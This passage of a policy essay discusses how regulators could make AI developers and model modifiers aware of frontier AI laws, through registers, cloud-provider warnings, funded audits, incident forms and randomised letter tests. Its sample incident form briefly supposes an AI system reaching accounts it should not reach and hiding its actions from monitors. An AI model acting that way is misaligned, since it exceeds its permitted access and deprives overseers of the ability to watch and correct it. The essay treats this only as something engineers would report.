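Legislators would still have to decide which operations count toward the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* would count only the main training run and leave out later refinement, which it put at about 1% of the total in most cases. That figure is out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that by mid-2025 industry observers put the share at 10% to 20%, and many expected it to rise. *Training Compute Thresholds* also leaves out refinement because counting it would bring in many more companies, including small ones that only adapt somebody else's model, and that reason still matters.

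Category names can also mislead companies. The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that "dual-use foundation models", "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and "frontier models" are similar but not synonymous. An engineer who knows the European term may not realise that an American law on frontier models concerns the same product.

### Who has to notice that the law applies

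Regulators could designate the companies covered, instead of relying on companies to identify themselves, as the four laws now do. Designation would be easier for frontier AI than it was for NIS2, because few companies can do frontier training runs and each does only one or two a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper also suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part in the regulatory scheme. A developer would then learn of its duties when it tried to buy chips, much as a bank learns of its duties when it applies for a licence.

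A self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes binding rules under a government supervisor, could also compile a list. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one for AI, whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Like the Austrian chamber, it could write to all its members about a new duty.

Under designation, a company that receives no letter may assume it is exempt. Regulators may also be too small to find every company. New York announced the first full-time hire for its AI oversight office only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). One official could easily identify the well-known developers but would have trouble finding a laboratory in Seoul whose model reaches New York through a reseller.

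It would be better to combine self-identification with letters from the regulator, as advocates of direct contact want for NIS2. The evidence that such letters work is good for simple duties but weaker for expensive ones.

### A register with a named person

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to join a state register by 1 January 2027, and the attorney general has announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. A free one-page form for every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, would cover the smaller developers that the register leaves out.

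The form should name a person responsible for the obligation. From 2012, UK employers had to enrol their staff in a workplace pension, starting with the largest employers and ending with the smallest. The Pensions Regulator asked each employer who was responsible for this duty so that it could send that person reminders (*Nominate a contact*). In its letters, it also asked for a second contact, who might be the employer's accountant, bookkeeper or payroll provider, according to *Employers with staging dates from May 2016 to expect letters*, by the payroll professionals' body CIPP. An accountant named as the second contact could then see a reminder that the owner had missed.

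At an AI developer, the named person could also be the one an engineer calls after an incident. In the EU, developers of the most capable models already have to decide who oversees risks, but a small laboratory may never have discussed who should.

Nobody has measured how much having firms name a person helps, because the Pensions Regulator combined it with letters, advertising and fines. A company could name a junior employee with no authority and forget to update the entry when that employee leaves. Asking a director to confirm the name every year would help. The names should stay off the public register, since criminals and foreign intelligence services could use them to impersonate the people listed.

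### Warnings from cloud providers and model-hosting sites

Cloud providers already deal with companies that have never heard of a law, because they bill them for computing. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that US cloud providers check the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computation, as banks do with their customers. Providers already record how many hours each customer uses each chip, and they can convert those hours into operations. They would track the total and start the checks before a customer reached the threshold.

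*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a broader role for cloud providers as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. Billing records are enough to estimate the most computation a customer could have used, and they are hard for customers to falsify. They cannot show what the customer used the chips for, because heavy use could come from training a model or from running a finished one for millions of users.

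Both proposals aim mainly to inform governments. So did a 2024 US Commerce Department plan to require reports from frontier developers and cloud providers, which Shepardson covered in *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers*. Requiring providers to inform their customers would be a smaller step. When an account passed half the threshold, the provider would have to send a message with the total so far, the laws that apply above the threshold, and a link to the registration form. The laboratory with 2,000 chips would pass half of 10²⁵ operations after 29 days and the full amount after 58, giving it about a month's warning. A notice on the order form would reach it even earlier.

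Warning customers avoids some of the objections to reporting them. Software that guesses what a customer is doing makes mistakes, and Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high if the provider reports its suspicions to a regulator. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, 40 of whom are training models, and the software is wrong about one in 20. It would correctly flag 38 customers and wrongly flag 48. Reporting those 48 to the government would be a serious mistake, but warning them would only mean sending 48 unnecessary emails.

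Privacy is also less of a problem with a notice on an invoice, since the provider would only tell customers about their own usage. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics considered identity checks in the cloud incompatible with privacy rules, and doubts that large-scale monitoring of how customers use models would be legally and commercially workable. Both objections are much weaker against an invoice notice.

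Such warnings would not reach everyone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a provider's records do not include a company's own data centre or the computing it rents elsewhere. A company that wants to avoid the rules could split a run between providers, as bank customers once split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. But the warnings are meant for companies that have never heard of the law, and those companies have no reason to split their runs.

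Warnings also work poorly at low compute thresholds. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 of the best chips of 2024 to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so few accounts would get a warning in error at that threshold. But 13 chips can reach the lowest threshold at which a company that modifies a model becomes a provider under EU rules. If every customer with 13 chips got a warning, they would all learn to ignore it.

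For these companies, a website where they download the model is a better place for a notice. Next to the download button, the site could state that the model took 3 × 10²³ operations to train, a figure companies often cannot find out for themselves, and that a company may become a provider in the EU if it uses more than 10²³ operations to train the model further. This would extend Heim and colleagues' proposal, which covers companies that rent out computing power. The sites would depend on developers to supply the figure, and anyone could copy the model to a site without the notice.

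Cloud providers might neglect the duty themselves. Egan and Heim write that US banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but few complied before regulators began enforcing the rule in 1985. After a $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston, reporting rose sharply, and customers became more evasive.

### Publishing decisions and passing them on

Regulators can keep their decisions private, announce only the firm's name and the fine, or also publish their reasons. The American press releases on workplace safety and the French cookie cases are fairly strong evidence that named cases affect firms that already know a rule. Frontier developers would learn most from the reasons. If California ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, the size of any fine would not help Google word its own promises, but an explanation of how officials interpreted the disputed sentence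 would, even if they found no violation.

Republishing decisions from other jurisdictions matters because firms seem to give foreign decisions less weight than domestic ones. American states could easily republish each other's decisions on frontier AI, since California and New York now require identical frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* adds that, for some duties, both states and Illinois will accept compliance with equivalent or stricter federal standards. A regulator that republished a decision could add a paragraph on whether it would have decided the same way. No study shows whether this would make firms pay more attention.

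In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York pass confidential safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A smaller state could then learn of a danger without building its own reporting system.

Publicity could also make developers more reluctant to report incidents. Leaving company names out of published reports would hardly help, because a reader who knows the industry could often guess which of 20 companies had the incident. Regulators could name companies they find in breach but keep incident reports confidential and publish only the lessons from them.

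### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with access to a developer's internal records could find duties that the developer has overlooked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audits cover the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. An auditor who examines all of this is more likely to notice an unreported incident than one who tests only the public model. A draft bill in Congress would require audits of large frontier developers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

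AI companies and philanthropists currently pay for most outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may end up approving whatever they see. They list alternatives, including payment by insurers, by business customers, from a regulator-run fund, or through an industry levy. They recommend none of these because there is so little evidence, and call for research instead.

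The best evidence, from polluting plants in Gujarat, favours paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random, though those auditors tested smoke and waste water rather than AI systems. The cost need not be an obstacle. If 20 developers had a combined revenue of $160 billion and each needed a $4 million audit, a levy of 0.05% of revenue would pay for all the audits. Insurers could also check developers, and they have a reason to be careful because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, but Talesh found that cyber insurers had not reduced data breaches.

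A shortage of auditors is the bigger difficulty. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff for frontier AI safety. If each of 20 audits took ten people half a year, the audits would use 100 person-years, a large part of what those staff can do in a year. Assigning auditors at random also works badly when only two organisations can test for a danger and one of them has advised the developer. For the first few years, a regulator might have to choose the best qualified auditor available and check some of the results itself.

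### Forms that an engineer can fill in

General guidance is easier for a regulator to defend, because it applies to everyone and promises nothing about any one company. Small firms, though, wanted specific advice. For a frontier developer, the equivalent of Sweden's data protection checklist for small firms would be an incident form that an engineer can complete in five minutes without knowing the law:

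- Did the system reach a computer or account that it should not have been able to reach?
- Could anyone outside the company have copied the model?
- Did the system hide what it was doing from the people monitoring it?
- Has anyone suffered harm, or could they within the next day?

An engineer who answered yes to any question would send the form to the named person, who would decide whether to report the event. The questions would have to be broader than the legal definitions, so most forms would not lead to a report.

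The Pensions Regulator sent a five-point checklist with its first letters to the largest UK employers, according to HR Magazine's *Countdown to pensions auto enrolment*, so even big companies may find one useful. But templates can turn a duty into paperwork. The EU provides a form for summarising training data, and many developers still filled it in sketchily or not at all. A company could also copy a template safety framework without changing anything in its laboratory. Templates therefore suit facts, such as dates, contacts and amounts of computation, better than a company's reasoning about its own risks. Support for templates comes mostly from researchers' judgement and from associations' reports of what small firms want. Nobody appears to have tested them by randomly sending some firms a template and others general guidance.

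### A duty on 20 developers

Suppose a law requires 20 developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Twenty is a high estimate, since Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* says New York's law applies in practice to a handful of major companies.

One official who spent 40 hours a year on each of the 20 developers would need 800 hours, about half a working year. The regulator can therefore call all of them and does not need publicity campaigns. In an invented example, all 20 have heard of the law, 19 accept that it covers them, 16 understand their duties correctly and 12 carry them out. Persuading the last developer that the law covers it would add less than one compliant company on average. Explaining the duties to all 19, with published reasons and individual answers, would add about two. Audits and penalties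 would add four if they made all 16 developers that understand their duties carry them out.

Ignorance of the rules would matter more among the companies' engineers than among their lawyers. Suppose the engineers see 30 reportable incidents a year and pass 18 to the legal team, which reports 16. If the lawyers reported all 18, the regulator would hear of two more. If the engineers passed on all 30 and the lawyers reported the same share as before, the total would rise to about 27. So the regulator should spend its time on audits and on making sure engineers know the rules.

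The regulator would still need a way to find a twenty-first developer that it has never heard of. Warnings from cloud providers would help if the company rents its chips. If the company owns them, the regulator might learn of it only when its model comes out.

### A duty on 20,000 companies

Suppose a law covers 20,000 companies that modify AI models or build them into their services. Each must keep a one-page record of its changes, name a contact, and tell the original developer about serious incidents. Only 8,000 know that the law covers them. The regulator can't call the other 12,000 because it doesn't know who they are, since business registers don't record who modifies AI models.

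The table shows what three kinds of message might achieve, with invented rates.

| Message | Unaware companies reached | Share of those that then judge their coverage correctly | Newly aware companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's letter to 100,000 likely firms | 60% | 30% | 2,160 |
| Notice from a cloud provider or model-hosting site | 75% | 15% | 1,350 |
| Mention by an accountant, adviser or trade association | 50% | 20% | 1,200 |
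| All three | | | about 4,140 |

The combined figure is lower than the sum because some companies would get several messages. It optimistically assumes that a company that ignores one message is no more likely than others to ignore the next. Even so, only about 12,100 of the 20,000 companies would know that the law covers them. If 60% of those that know act, the number of compliant companies would rise from 4,800 to about 7,300. A good template that raised that share to 75% would bring the number to about 9,100.

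The UK's pension reform is the best precedent for reaching so many firms. It covered more than 1.45 million employers, and the regulator planned to send each at least two letters. By January 2016, over 90% of the first 12,000 or so small employers had complied, according to CIPP's *Thousands of small employers complete their workplace pensions duties* (2016), although some did so only after enforcement action. The regulator had to keep enforcing, and in the year to March 2018 it issued 60,952 compliance notices and 28,864 fixed penalties, according to The Pensions Regulator's *Automatic enrolment Commentary and analysis* (2018).

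Accountants and payroll administrators were unusually well informed about the UK's automatic enrolment pension reform. Out-Law News' *Automatic enrolment awareness improving, but small UK firms must act now* (2015) reported that 95% of accountants and 100% of payroll administrators had heard of the reform, and 77% of accountants understood its main elements. Reaching firms with AI obligations is harder. The pension reform covered every employer, so almost no letter went to the wrong firm, and employers already had somebody who ran the payroll. No comparable adviser sees a company every month and knows which AI models it has modified.

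A better solution might be to make compliance depend less on whether companies know about the rule. Some German website owners became compliant because their hosting service fixed the fault for them. Similarly, a model-hosting site could create the record of changes automatically whenever a company uploads a modified model. If half the 20,000 companies used such sites, 10,000 would have the record, more than the three messages and the template achieved together. They would still not know they had to report incidents, and companies that keep their modified models on their own computers would get no help. The law would have to require the hosting sites to create the record, and there are few enough of them for a regulator to call.

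### Measuring whether firms act

Before registration begins, a regulator should publish an estimate of how many companies the law covers, with an error range. In Germany, the argument over the figure of 29,500 organisations started after registrations had fallen short of expectations, when every side had a reason to prefer a particular number.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives such a range, forecasting with 90% confidence that between 45 and 148 models will have passed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. The paper adds that its data probably make this an underestimate. If companies had registered 40 models by then, between 11% and 73% would be missing. Publishing such a wide range would be awkward for a regulator that wants to announce success, but it would be honest.

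The regulator could narrow the range around the estimate of 20,000 companies by checking a random sample by hand. If the law covers 80 of 1,000 firms drawn from a register of 250,000, the best estimate is 20,000, with a range of about 15,800 to 24,200.

The regulator also needs to survey firms before the duty begins, to set a baseline and leave time to correct mistakes. In November 2014 the Pensions Regulator surveyed employers whose duties would start between June and November 2015. Over two-thirds knew their start date, and 65% of the smallest employers had heard of the reform, compared with 86% of those with five to 49 staff. The Pensions Regulator still had more than six months to reach the others.

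A survey on AI duties should ask companies what they do with models before asking whether the law covers them, so that researchers can compare the two answers. Which firms take part matters as much. The UK government's *Employers’ Pension Provision Survey 2019* drew employers from the official business register and interviewed 2,968 organisations, 44% of those approached. If half the respondents to an AI survey with that response rate judged their coverage correctly, the true share among all firms approached could be anywhere from 22% to 78%, depending on the 56% that did not take part. The extremes are unlikely, but the smallest and least aware firms probably answer less often.

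To find out whether its letters caused a change, the regulator would need to send them in random order, as in the test for data brokers, because neither a survey nor a register can show this. Suppose it writes to 2,000 of 4,000 likely companies now and to the rest in six months. If 22% of the first group and 12% of the second have registered by then, the letter raised registration by about ten percentage points, give or take two. The regulator could compare letters with cloud providers' notices in the same way. To test reaching companies through their accountants, it would have to randomly choose accountants rather than clients, because an accountant who hears of the duty will probably mention it to every client. For fairness, the regulator should fine nobody in either group for registering late until all of them have had a letter.

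Sending letters to a random half of firms would not work as a test with only 20 developers. If nine of the ten developers with a letter complied and six of the ten without one did, the difference could easily be chance. It would also be reckless to leave ten frontier developers uninformed. But a developer has hundreds of engineers, so it could give the incident form to a random half of them, later describe the same invented incident to everyone, and count how many in each half would report it to the right person.
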